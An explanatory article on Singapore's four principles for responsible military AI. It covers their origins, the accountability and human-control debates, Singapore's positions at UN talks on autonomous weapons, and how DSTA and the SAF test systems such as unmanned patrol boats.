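# Singapore's principles for responsible military use of AI

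## The four principles and where they came from, 2021 to 2025

Singapore's principles for the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) are four short guidelines under the headings responsible, reliable, robust and safe. The Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) established them in 2021 for its own development and use of AI, and they are not legally binding. In *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), the legal scholar Rain Liivoja counts them among several sets of principles that states have drawn up while no law deals specifically with AI in war. Singapore has published very little about them, mostly in one minister's speeches and two papers that the government sent to the United Nations.

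MINDEF makes defence policy, the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) carry it out, and the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) acquires and develops the SAF's technology. In 2022 the SAF added a fourth service, the Digital and Intelligence Service, to the army, navy and air force. Ng Eng Hen, Minister for Defence until 2025, said at a roundtable in February 2025 that one of the new service's main priorities is to apply new technologies, especially AI, across the SAF's operations. He said in *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2025) that MINDEF had assumed AI would become part of military operations, and had asked only how quickly this would happen and how large a role AI would have.

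This interest usually stems from a shortage of people. An executive of ST Engineering, the Singaporean defence company, told Shephard Media that a small country with limited military manpower has to rely on technology. He has a commercial interest, but MINDEF has reasoned similarly. According to Shephard Media's *Singapore leverages unmanned and AI tech*, the SAF began live trials of more unmanned and AI systems to overcome the island's constraints, and Ng credited technology with helping to reduce defence spending from 30% of the national budget in one decade to about 19% in the three years before he spoke. Money is less of a constraint than manpower, since the defence budget has exceeded US$10 billion a year since 2005 and is among the twenty largest in the world, according to Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS, 2026). Some experts expect the United States and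 China to become the only two AI superpowers, but Michael Raska, in *AI in Defence Strategies of Small States*, also sees openings for small and middle powers.

### The announcement of October 2021

Ng made the principles public on 12 October 2021 at the Singapore Defence Technology Summit, a meeting of defence officials, engineers and company heads. Much of his speech, *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2021), was about the First World War. Telegraph cables and longer-range artillery had made that war far more destructive than people had imagined, and Ng wanted his audience to consider whether they only supplied technology or also had some part in preventing conflict. He named three areas of danger: cyberattacks, the contest in space, and autonomous technologies and AI.

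He first said that armed forces collect more data than they can digest in the confusion of battle, and that AI might help them make better and faster decisions. He then asked whether anyone can tolerate mistakes that are extremely rare but kill innocent people or bring on "consequences from which there can be no retreat".

Whether an AI system is acceptable depends on what its errors could lead to, as well as how often it makes them. A surveillance program that misidentified one vessel in 100,000 would have an excellent record, but if it checked a million sightings a year, it would still make ten such mistakes. If its output fed into a decision to fire, one of those mistakes may be enough to start a crisis. Ng asked what safeguards engineers should build into AI "for robustness and accountability", but left the question open for the summit to consider.

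Ng mentioned the principles further on, in half a sentence. He said Singapore had that year established "the preliminary AI guiding principles of Responsible, Safe, Reliable and Robust" for its defence establishment, and would continue to take part in international work on AI. He did not define the four words, explain why the principles were preliminary, or say when a final version would follow.

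In the sentence before, Ng had cited a civilian document, the Model AI Governance Framework. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission released it in January 2019 as practical guidance for organisations that use AI, and published a second edition in 2020. *Governing AI* (2025), in the Singaporean public-service journal ETHOS, describes the framework's two guiding principles. Decisions made by AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric, meaning technically safe or subject to enough human intervention to make them safe. Ng mentioned the two documents together without claiming that one came from the other, and they are only loosely similar. Both include safety, but fairness and transparency are not among the four military headings, and protection against an enemy is not one of the framework's two principles.

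### From four words to ten sentences

The earliest public definitions of the principles appear to date from 9 May 2024, when Singapore sent the United Nations its views on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In the paper, which is in the annex to a United Nations report on the subject, Singapore gave each principle two or three sentences, naming a risk and then setting out what developers and users should do about it. Singapore no longer called the principles "preliminary" and did not explain how they had become final.

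It did say where they came from: officials had spent several years consulting defence engineers and planners, specialists in international law, and people who work on policy. The names and advice of those consulted do not seem to be public. The public record also does not show when officials wrote the definitions. If the consultations ended before October 2021, the definitions may already have existed when Ng spoke, and he chose to announce only the headings. If they continued afterwards, as the word "preliminary" might suggest, officials filled in the definitions some time before May 2024.

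Ng gave a shorter version on 10 September 2024, at a ministerial roundtable in Seoul during the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2024) he spoke of responsible, robust, reliable and safe AI "under four broad areas":

- accountability for the outcomes of AI systems
- appropriate levels of testing and assurance
- design, from the very beginning, that deals with cyber and adversarial threats
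- the risks of AI failure

These definitions are less detailed than the ones Singapore had sent to the United Nations four months earlier, but Ng also placed the principles within national policy. He presented them as the defence sector's part of the National AI Strategy 2.0, under which each sector must develop a detailed framework for governing AI. MINDEF had its principles two years before the government launched that strategy in December 2023, so it would be fairer to say that the existing principles fitted the new strategy.

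In a second set of *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2024), given at a luncheon the same day, Ng argued for settling the rules early. He said that governments had let social media companies build their businesses on mass consumption before requiring safeguards, and that some would now say it is too late to add them. With AI in military platforms, conventional or nuclear, the same delay could be "catastrophic, devastating and even existential". He was still worried, as he had been three years earlier, about mistakes that cannot be reversed.

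The fullest official account came in 2025, when the Government of Singapore replied to a United Nations request for views on military AI with *Singapore's National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is undated. It mentions a February 2025 meeting of Southeast Asian defence ministers, and the United Nations summarised the replies in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), a report of 5 June, so Singapore probably wrote it between those dates. The definitions match those of May 2024 almost word for word, but the earlier text was about weapons and this one is about military AI in general. They therefore apply just as much to decision support systems, software that analyses or recommends while a person decides.

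The government's 2025 paper also makes the new claim that the principles "have informed" Singapore's approach to the development, testing, training and deployment of military AI. Singapore's representative used stronger wording at the United Nations Security Council in September 2025, saying that the principles "guide our approach" to developing, testing and deploying such systems (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Neither statement specifies whether an engineer can fail a system for breaching a principle, and the 2025 paper gives no example of a project that changed because of one.

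MINDEF appears not to have published a full text of the principles. When Liivoja compared the principles of several states and organisations in May 2025, he cited a Pentagon memorandum for the United States and a policy paper with an annex for the United Kingdom, but for Singapore he cited two of Ng's speeches and the 2024 paper to the United Nations. The closest thing to a standing text is *Disarmament*, an undated web page from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which gives the same four definitions in ten sentences, or about 155 words. MINDEF may well have a longer internal version with procedures and thresholds, but outsiders have only those ten sentences to work from.

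### What each principle covers

Singapore's "responsible" principle covers emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed or expected and which arises from a system's training or from its contact with the world and other systems. For example, patrol drones rewarded for keeping unknown boats in view might spread out sensibly in trials. Over a crowded strait, they might all chase the same boat or follow it across a border, because their reward didn't penalise either. In its 2024 paper in the United Nations report, Singapore said that unexpected AI behaviour in the critical functions of an autonomous weapon could cause unintended escalation, friendly fire, or unlawful harm to civilians.

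Singapore's first remedy is to require that AI systems have a well-defined intended use. If the engineers have checked the drones only for open water, a commander who knows this will not send them into the strait. This is also the only demand on AI systems themselves that Singapore words with "must" rather than "should".

The other remedy is to hold both developers and users responsible for the outcomes of AI systems. This does not in itself make the drones less likely to cross the border, but it gives people a strong reason to find out beforehand whether they would. Singapore does not say how developers and users divide the responsibility. This matters because DSTA, as Ng told the 2021 summit, acquires and adapts commercial AI tools, and the developer of a component may be a company that never intended it for military use.

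The "reliable" principle covers ordinary errors that don't involve emergent behaviour, such as when a program that reads radar tracks mistakes a flock of birds for a drone. Singapore wants AI systems "tested and assured to a level appropriate for their intended use", where assurance means evidence, mostly from testing, that a system is fit for a stated use. The level therefore depends on how much harm an error could do. Software that picks out hostile aircraft needs a higher level of assurance than software that forecasts demand for spare parts, which can be wrong fairly often before anyone gets hurt.

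This is about as close as Singapore has come to answering Ng's 2021 question. On this view, how many rare mistakes are tolerable depends on what the system is for. That seems right but leaves out the difficult part, since Singapore has published no acceptable error rate for any class of use and the definitions do not identify who decides whether a level of testing is appropriate.

Bias, which here means error that leans in one direction, also falls under "reliable". If the training pictures for a ship-recognition program show mostly steel cargo vessels, the program may keep misreading wooden fishing boats, and a good average score will hide the fault if the test contains few fishing boats. Liivoja notes that the other sets of principles he compared treat bias and harm as a separate matter. Singapore treats bias as an engineering defect for testers to find and reduce. That is practical, and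 perhaps more likely to get the defect fixed than a general appeal to fairness, but testers may focus on the number of errors and pay less attention to who suffers from them.

Singapore also asks for consistent output, so that a radar picture that triggers an alarm at noon also triggers one a minute later. Consistent output can still be inaccurate, because a program may misread fishing boats every time.

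Singapore defines "robust" as protection against malicious actors who exploit AI. This is narrower than the sense engineers often use, in which a robust system keeps working in heavy rain or with a damaged sensor. Singapore distinguishes two kinds of threat. A cyber threat is an attack on the computers, such as an intruder breaking into the network and altering the data that a targeting program receives. An adversarial AI threat targets how the model recognises things. An enemy might paint a pattern on a missile launcher that makes an image-recognition model label it a civilian lorry, or slip false examples into the training data months before. Ordinary network security would not detect the painted launcher, because no one has broken into anything.

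Explainability is under the same heading, which is slightly odd. It is meant to reduce the "black box effect", in which a model makes so many internal calculations that even its developers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Singapore's response is good documentation of the development process. Records of the training data and design changes would help investigators trace tampering, which may be why Singapore groups explainability with enemy attack, although it does not give its reasons. But these records only show how a model was developed. An officer who wants to know why the program has just flagged a particular ship would need a further explanation, which none of the four definitions commits Singapore to providing.

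"Safe" concerns failure in safety-critical contexts, where a malfunction can injure or kill people or wreck equipment. AI systems should be safe for the "deployed platforms", such as the vehicle or aircraft that carries the software, and for the assets and personnel around them. If a driverless truck in a convoy fails to brake, the truck and the soldiers walking beside it are both at risk. Hariz Baharudin reported in *SAF looking to AI to reduce training risks, says Ng Eng Hen* that the SAF have been exploring whether AI could identify risks in real time during exercises. If instructors came to rely on such a monitor, a missed warning would be a safety-critical failure.

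This definition does not name civilians, and "personnel" normally means an organisation's own people. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, contains little about the safety of one's own troops, but Liivoja finds that human rights law covers it to a significant extent. Humanitarian law is largely about protecting civilians, and Singapore deals with it outside the four principles. At the start of its 2025 submission, before setting out the principles, Singapore states that military AI should comply with applicable international law throughout its life cycle. Liivoja does not take the absence of a separate principle of lawfulness as indifference, since Singapore accepts the duty to obey the law anyway. The legal limits are firmer than the four principles, none of which rules out any type of system. In its 2024 paper, Singapore supported prohibiting the use of autonomous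 weapons that are incapable of complying with humanitarian law.

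## Who is accountable when an AI system acts

Singapore's rule is that "both developers and users are responsible for the outcomes of AI systems," so an engineer cannot claim that the job ended at delivery, and a commander cannot blame the software. Hard cases usually involve several people. Suppose an armed drone boat guarding an anchorage sinks a fishing vessel at night. The engineers had trained its recognition software on too few wooden boats, the commander had sent it closer to shore than the tests covered, and the operator had four seconds to cancel the attack and did nothing. The rule makes all of them responsible but leaves open how to divide the blame. The Government of Singapore also has not explained whether "responsible" means open to prosecution, subject to military discipline, or simply obliged to account for what happened.

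The rule also leaves open whether a person must approve each use of force. That is a matter of human control, meaning a person's actual ability to understand, direct and stop a system. Human accountability means that people and institutions, not machines, answer for what the system does. Either can exist without the other. A minister may have to resign over an attack that nobody in the ministry knew about, and an operator with a working stop button may escape blame because the orders were to leave the system running. Singapore comes closest to requiring control when it asks for well-defined intended uses, since somebody has to decide in advance where and when the drone boat may fire, but a boat that fires without a person's approval could still meet that requirement.

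Two analysts at RSIS wrote about this problem in 2024, after the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel had used an AI system called Lavender to find bombing targets in Gaza with minimal human oversight. The Israeli military denied this and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Raska (2024) argued in *Israeli Forces Display Power of AI, but it is a Double-edged Sword* that armed forces need to build human oversight and accountability into such systems, and that this has significant implications for Singapore's defence.

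*Military AI Governance* (2024), by Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, examines who would be accountable for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon system. Only humans can be criminally responsible, but the people involved may not have known the specific target, time or place of the attack. It may be impossible to attribute the killing to the manufacturer, programmer, commander or operator, a problem known as the accountability gap. Liu thinks the gap may be smaller for decision support systems, because a person still makes the decision. However, the operators of Lavender, one such system, allegedly served only as a "rubber stamp". If so, investigators could blame them for approving decisions over which they had little control.

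Liu advised Singapore to use its standing in international forums to draw attention to decision support systems, and to train policymakers in how humanitarian law applies to these systems. Neither analyst describes how the SAF supervise their own systems, and MINDEF has published very little on the subject.

### What officials said in 2025 and 2026

At the Seoul Defense Dialogue on 9 September 2025, Singapore's Senior Minister of State for Defence, Zaqy Mohamad, said that "Autonomous does not mean unaccountable" and that humans "must still own the consequences" of AI on the battlefield (Mohamad, 2025, *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad*). He assumed that some systems will act autonomously. People can own the consequences of an attack they did not choose, so his promise of accountability did not include a promise of human control.

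Singapore's foreign minister was blunter about how little control may remain, telling the United Nations Security Council on 25 September that human fingers are "often not on the triggers" in today's wars because armies have so many targets to identify and deal with at once (Balakrishnan, 2025, *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*). He was describing other countries' wars, and "often" may be too strong. According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, activists themselves count only a few instances of drones striking independently, with no widespread rollout.

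Balakrishnan also argued that deterrence has worked for eighty years because each side assumed it was dealing with people who had inhibitions and instinctively valued life. This is a reason to want human control as well as accountability, since holding an official accountable after an AI system had helped to start a nuclear war would do little good.

Mohamad (2026), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Zaqy Mohamad*, told aerospace engineers in Singapore in February 2026 that the kill chain, the sequence of detecting a target, deciding what to do and acting, is "increasingly compressed into seconds". He described warfare as accelerating "beyond human cognitive limits" and wanted AI to assess and rank threats and speed up the response. Without it, he warned, Singapore risked being outpaced and outfought. He did not discuss who would be accountable for a response that nobody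 had time to check. He did say that AI is about augmenting humans and not replacing them, but he said this when discussing software development and productivity, where the claim is much easier to defend than in air defence.

Chan Chun Sing, Ng's successor as defence minister, took questions from the public at a Straits Times forum on 24 June 2026. According to the Tamil-language newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026), he said that AI can speed up making sense of information, identifying targets and choosing weapons for them, but warned against trusting technology too much. He said that people must remain part of every military operation so that they do not hand responsibility to an algorithm they don't understand.

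Chan went further than Mohamad had in Seoul, because he wanted people to take part and to understand what they are relying on. But a commander who plans an operation and orders it has taken part in it, even if it lasts for days and includes hundreds of strikes. So Chan's remarks, as reported, do not commit the SAF to having a person approve each strike.

The most direct treatment is *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong* (Leong, 2026), a speech by a senior MINDEF civil servant at a dinner for the Digital Defence Symposium in Singapore on 20 July 2026. Leong said that technology was turning from a tool into "an actor in its own right". Ten months earlier, Mohamad had still called it a tool. Leong was referring to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. His examples of agents already at work came from cyber defence, such as hunting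 for malicious software, but he said that agents in a military setting could execute "highly consequential actions, including lethal tasks". He did not say that the SAF had given any agent such a task.

Leong asked who is accountable as armed forces automate more, and "how do we design for accountability". He left the design for others to work out, but part of his answer was that people and institutions must carry responsibility because machines cannot. Including institutions is useful because a ministry can investigate, pay compensation and change its procedures even when no individual was clearly at fault. It could also let individuals avoid responsibility. Leong seems to have seen this risk, since he told senior officials and commanders that they could not delegate the problem to IT teams.

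Prime Minister Lawrence Wong used the stronger word in September 2026, when he joined 19 other national leaders and the European Commission in a declaration on the most advanced AI models. He wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Wong was writing about AI in general, so his statement is hard to read as a rule for the SAF.

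### Decisions faster than anyone can review

Mohamad's two speeches are consistent only if a person can be accountable for a decision that nobody had time to review. Air defence is the most obvious example. On 13 April 2024 Israel and its partners intercepted more than 300 drones and missiles from Iran, and Raska credits AI algorithms with the split-second allocation of targets. If one person had spent five seconds checking each of 300 interceptions, the checks would have taken 25 minutes. More reviewers would help, but each would still have only seconds and would mostly be relying on the system's own account of events. They would also have a strong reason to approve each interception, because they would know that a wrong refusal could let a missile through.

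Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at United Nations talks in March, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This argument has considerable merit, because people normally blame someone only for what that person could have foreseen and prevented. Punishing the drone boat's operator, who had four seconds to read a screen, looks more like finding a scapegoat, and it would not make the next operator any better at reading one that quickly.

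The best reply is that people can be held accountable for earlier decisions. Long before the boat fired, engineers chose the training data, testers accepted the results, someone set the limits on where it could operate, and a commander ordered it to sea. They had days or months to think. A commander who lays a minefield does not choose who will enter it, but still has to answer for where the mines are and whether the warning signs went up. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similarly broad view. Its delegate to the United Nations' 2025 expert talks wanted the term "human user" to cover commanders and others who plan and decide on attacks, as well as operators (*2nd Meeting*, 2025). Singapore's rule fits this approach because it includes developers and requires a defined use.

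Holding the people who give the order accountable works well when they can foresee what the system will do. If a ship's captain switches on automatic missile defences over open sea, almost anything the system shoots at will be a missile, and the captain can fairly answer for all of it. It works much less well for a drone that searches a town for an hour, because a school bus may stop beside the target forty minutes after the order. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but nobody could have taken the people on that bus into account when the drone took off.

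So a person can answer for a decision they never reviewed if they understood the system and set tight enough limits on its area, running time and targets. With looser limits, someone needs to be able to step in during the attack. Leong's agents make this harder, because an agent that works out its own steps is useful partly because it does things nobody listed beforehand.

Responsibility spread over many people and several years may also end up with no one, which is Liu's accountability gap. To design for accountability, MINDEF would probably have to name the person behind each important decision, record what that person knew at the time, and give them the authority to refuse. Singapore already wants developers to document how they build a system, but it has not published a similar requirement for the decision to deploy one. In a statement published by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, Singapore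 said that the SAF integrates the principles of humanitarian law into all levels of training and operations. That should help commanders recognise an unlawful order, but they also need to know how the software behaves outside its test conditions.

### Singapore's position on autonomous weapon systems

States have been discussing whether to turn such limits into law at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Singapore joined the convention late. It deposited its accession in September 2023 and became a party in March 2024, according to *Statement by Ms Jasmine Lim, Delegate of the Permanent Mission of Singapore* (Lim, 2024). Two months later it submitted the paper supporting a ban on the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

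In January 2025 Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) called it "imperative" to develop humanitarian law in a principled way to account for new methods of warfare, and mentioned autonomous weapons as one source of new demands. Russia and the United States, by contrast, argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In February 2025 Singapore and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research co-hosted Asia-Pacific consultations on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

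Singapore appears to have preferred a narrow definition of an autonomous weapon. At the expert talks in March 2025, Israel's delegate said that Singapore and South Korea were among the states that wanted a weapon to count only if it can do all three of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Israel's own reason was that a looser wording would cover ordinary homing missiles, which armies have used for decades. The ICRC objected that a strict test could leave out weapons that matter. It takes "identify" to mean specifying the type of target, and "select" to mean picking out a particular one. On that reading, if an officer tells a drone to look for radar trucks and the drone then finds and destroys one by itself, the officer did the identifying and the drone might escape the rules. Singapore may understand "identify" differently, but the choice of definition affects how many weapons any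 rule on human control would cover.

In October 2025, Ariel Koh welcomed the expert group's progress and called the group the appropriate forum (Koh, 2025, *Statement by Ariel Koh, Delegate to the 80th UN General Assembly*). Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs hopes states will agree on "the elements of an instrument" to govern these weapons. It does not specify a binding treaty, and the group's mandate also left the nature of the instrument open.

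The experts found human control especially hard to put into words. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu and Harjani, 2026) attributes this mainly to the ambiguity of "judgement" and "control", which humanitarian law had never defined. The draft that states discussed in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". A government could read this as requiring human approval of every strike in a crowded city, but only limits set in advance for a ship defending itself at sea.

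At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, Singapore commented on how predictable and reliable a weapon must be. According to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate supported France and Australia, which wanted to restore "adequately or sufficiently" before "predictable" and "reliable". Australia argued that a system must be predictable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law. Singapore takes much the same approach to testing under its "reliable" principle.

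The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. In November, seven countries, not including Singapore, proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed at a conference where any state could block a decision. States agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reported. Until they agree on more, the SAF's autonomous weapons are subject to existing humanitarian law and whatever limits MINDEF sets itself.

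## How Singapore's defence engineers and armed forces apply the principles

Singapore says the four principles have informed its approach to military AI, from development and testing to training and deployment. The public evidence for this claim consists of a handful of systems, and MINDEF has published substantial test results for only one of them.

### Drone boats in the Singapore Strait

That system is the navy's fleet of four unmanned patrol boats, each 16.9 metres long and armed with a 12.7 mm gun. DSTA and DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research body, studied traffic in the strait and wrote an algorithm to avoid collisions. According to MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* of March 2021, they tested it in simulation for more than nine months before starting sea trials with a safety crew on board. Ng Eng Hen announced the principles seven months after the fact sheet, so the principles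 may describe practices the engineers already followed.

Engineers call this kind of work verification and validation. *Building A Simulation Environment For Autonomy Verification And Validation*, a report from DSTA's youth science programme, defines verification as ensuring that a vessel has been built correctly, and validation as checking that it is safe and can fulfil its purpose. A boat could pass the first check and fail the second if, for example, its software gave way exactly as the written rules require but caused trouble among fishing crews who ignore those rules.

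The engineers had no established global standard to test against, according to DSTA's *Making Waves in Maritime Security* (2025). They wrote a framework with the navy, borrowed practices from other kinds of autonomous systems, and asked foreign defence and maritime experts to review it. *Navy's unmanned vessels patrolling S'pore waters* (Tham, 2025) reports that these experts came from countries including Britain, France, the United States and the Netherlands.

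The boats began operational patrols in January 2025. MINDEF's *The Republic of Singapore Navy's Unmanned Surface Vessels* reports 12 million km in simulation without a collision and more than 1,000 hours of autonomous operation at sea without anyone needing to intervene. MINDEF equates the simulated distance with 26 years of real-world testing, which works out at one boat running day and night at about 28 knots.

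The hours at sea are fewer but stronger evidence, because a simulation contains only the situations that its makers recorded or thought of. But if the need to intervene arises at random and at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without an intervention show with 95% confidence only that the boats need one less than about once every 330 hours. A boat can stay out for 36 hours, so the boats could still need an intervention in one of every nine or so long patrols. That rate is probably fine with an operator watching from shore, but the 1,000 hours would be weak evidence for relying on a boat that nobody watched.

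British government scientists advise in Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* that anyone who finds no negative evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough. DSTA's published results contain only the zeros, though it may well have found and fixed many faults along the way.

The results also concern steering, which the boats do by themselves, while a two-person team on shore operates the warning systems, the laser dazzler and the gun. The collision-avoidance software is rules-based, which generally makes it easier to check than a model that has learned from examples. Recognising objects at sea is harder to test. In January 2026 DSTA agreed with the Korean Register, a South Korean body that certifies ships, to develop a framework for assessing AI-based perception on unmanned vessels, as MarineLink's *DSTA, Korean Register Advance Verification and Validation for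 Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2026) reported. The partners want their work to help shape international standards, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Singapore's DSTA signs MOU for unmanned surface vehicles*, but they do not appear to have published any results yet.

The boats are mainly a test of "safe", one of the four principles. Singapore's definition of it does not name civilians, but the engineers seem to have interpreted it broadly enough to include them. More than 1,000 vessels pass through the strait every day, and much of the testing was about not hitting them.

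### The SAF AI Centre and DSTA's partners

The SAF established an AI Centre in 2024. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the command that now runs the centre lists its jobs as promoting innovation, speeding up the adoption of AI and building the SAF's own expertise, but does not mention testing or assurance. The centre's head, Shawn Kan, named safe, reliable and robust AI as a key focus, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* (2025). He left out "responsible", but one remark is weak evidence of the centre's priorities. The larger concern is that the centre would have a conflict of interest if it also decided which systems were ready, because its job is to speed up adoption. MINDEF does not seem to have said publicly who makes that decision.

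GovInsider also reported that DSTA was working with industry, academia and researchers on frameworks for verifying and validating autonomous systems that use AI. It attributed this to Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, who spoke at the Singapore Defence Technology Summit in March 2025. DSTA does not appear to have published the frameworks.

That same month, Ng Eng Hen said in a speech that he wanted the SAF to be "smart and sophisticated buyers" who are not "enticed by hype" (MINDEF, 2025). He was worried about wasting money and time, but checking a vendor's accuracy figures to avoid waste is also part of what the "reliable" principle requires.

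The clearest public target for the "robust" principle comes from a research competition that a MINDEF directorate and DSO helped to organise. A*STAR's *AI Singapore Grand Challenge in Robust AI* describes the task of designing vision systems for autonomous vehicles that recover at least 80% of their original accuracy after a physical attack, such as a misleading pattern on a road sign. A system that was right 95% of the time before an attack would have to be right at least 76% of the time after it. That is a respectable research goal, but meeting it would not make a vehicle safe enough to drive among soldiers.

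Janes reported that DSTA also places engineers inside SAF units and on overseas exercises to build and test prototypes. Ng Eng Hen told Baharudin that before the SAF had such mixed teams, engineers would propose a solution and soldiers would later point out that it did not quite work. One engineer, Thio Zheng Yang, says in DSTA's *Accelerating Innovation from Lab to Battlefield* that being in the field "always reveals the gaps in theory". Working together helps with validation, because the people who will use a system find its faults early. It does less to make testing independent, because an engineer who has spent months building a tool with a unit may not judge it impartially.

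### What level of testing is appropriate

DSTA and the French company Thales announced a joint laboratory in April 2025. Their engineers had already spent five months working on machine-learning software to reduce false alarms in drone detection. Mönch's *DSTA and Thales announce AI-driven Co-Lab to strengthen Singapore's Defence Systems* describes the software as helping operators detect drones faster and more accurately. Thales said its AI for critical systems has to meet armed forces' strict requirements for reliability, safety and security, according to ASDNews' *DSTA and Thales Announce AI-Driven Co-Lab* (2025). The partners do not seem to have published false-alarm rates from before and after this work.

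An illustration shows why those rates matter. The numbers are invented and are not DSTA data. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile drones and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Over some period it examines 10,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile drones and 9,990 are birds, hobby drones and other harmless things. On average it will flag 9.9 of the hostile drones and 99.9 of the harmless objects. The share of its alarms that are real is therefore

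9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%.

Both error rates are only 1%, yet about ten in every eleven alarms are false because harmless objects are so much more common. The detector may still be good enough to alert an operator, who can check each of the 110 alarms with a camera. Operators who keep seeing birds may eventually stop looking carefully, so even this use needs testing with real people. The detector would be far too inaccurate for automatic firing, since the weapon would shoot at about 100 harmless objects to hit 10 drones. For nine out of ten alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless object in 9,000.

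The setting matters just as much. If half of the 10,000 objects were hostile, as they might be during a mass attack, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. "Tested to a level appropriate for the intended use" is therefore a useful standard only if the intended use specifies where, when and against what the system will operate.

Proving a low error rate also takes a lot of testing. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999 to the power *n* chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 trials. So a tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 error-free trials, or about 4,700 trials if one error occurs. Showing a rate below 1 in 9,000 would take about 27,000 error-free trials.

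Those trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand video frames of one drone on a sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The old results can also become irrelevant if an enemy changes the shape of its drones or a developer changes the software.

### From target detection to mission autonomy

The SAF have brought AI into finding and striking targets at Exercise Forging Sabre, which they hold every two years. For the 2019 exercise, two years before the principles, DSTA built software to help operators detect targets in cities and other complex surroundings (DSTA, 2019). The command system at the 2021 exercise included algorithms that match weapons to targets, and the SAF added AI-driven modules in 2023, according to Janes (2023).

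The 2023 exercise also included drone swarms. Pioneer's *SAF tests robodogs, drone swarms at US exercise* describes a large Heron 1 drone watching a wide area while a swarm of smaller drones flies autonomously to search for hidden targets. The drones send what they find to a command post, where commanders choose what to strike with. The swarm tests the "responsible" principle, because several drones reacting to one another can behave in ways nobody planned. The detection and matching software tests the "reliable" principle. Commanders still decide in this account, but they choose among targets that software has found and are unlikely to notice one that it missed.

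More than 800 people took part in the September 2025 exercise in Idaho, according to MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2025). It included live firing, which the SAF's magazine, Pioneer, called a measure of their ability to find and strike targets. Mohamad later said that air force developers had updated the command system during the exercise, using automation and AI-assisted tools to add new sources of data. He was pleased with how quickly they adapted. But earlier test results may no longer hold after each update. Developers can rerun a standard set of tests after every change, and the air force may well do so, but Mohamad did not mention it. MINDEF does not appear to have published error rates for the swarms or the strike software at any of these exercises, or the conditions under which operators must stop using them.

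Gaia, a generative AI assistant, is used for much less dangerous work. It helps staff in MINDEF and the SAF find information, write reports and answer policy questions. DSTA developed it in 2023 and unveiled it in September 2025. Ng Wei Kai (2025) reported in *New Gen AI tool accelerates workflows across Mindef, SAF* that DSTA can swap one large language model for another to suit each task. This complicates the "reliable" principle, since a new model may make different mistakes from the one the testers checked.

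DSTA also intends to tune Gaia with real data so that it can support day-to-day decisions and operations. An invented fact in a draft policy answer is embarrassing, but a colleague will probably catch it, whereas one in a summary of enemy positions could get people killed. If Gaia moves from office work towards operations, it will need more testing because its intended use will have changed, even if the software stays the same. The newspaper's account does not give error rates or describe safeguards.

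DSTA's partnership with Anduril, an American defence technology company, goes further towards autonomy. They are using Anduril's Lattice for Mission Autonomy software to develop behaviours that let unmanned systems work together, and planned to demonstrate them in simulation over a year, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. Anduril expects the software to increase the air force's "effectiveness, lethality, and deterrent capability". In February 2026 Mohamad still described the aim as exploring mission autonomy for aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones. Neither partner seems to have published results from the simulations or limits on what the software may do.

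This project may be the hardest test of the "responsible" principle. Unexpected behaviour is most likely when several machines plan together, and one of the developers, Anduril, is a foreign company. To find out why a group of drones behaved unexpectedly, DSTA would need enough access to Anduril's software and records to reconstruct what happened. Their contract may provide this access, but the public cannot tell.

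The most recent evidence is more encouraging about safeguards. At Exercise Wallaby in Australia in October 2026, the air force tested a system that cuts the time to plan a helicopter mission from two hours to 20 minutes. Separate software agents process each kind of data, and another layer combines their work into a draft plan. *RSAF trials new tools at Exercise Wallaby* (Wong Man Shun, 2026) reports that a human must approve the plan, and that the developers built a "white-box" system whose reasoning operators can follow. Letting operators follow the reasoning goes beyond the documentation of development that Singapore's definition of "robust" requires.

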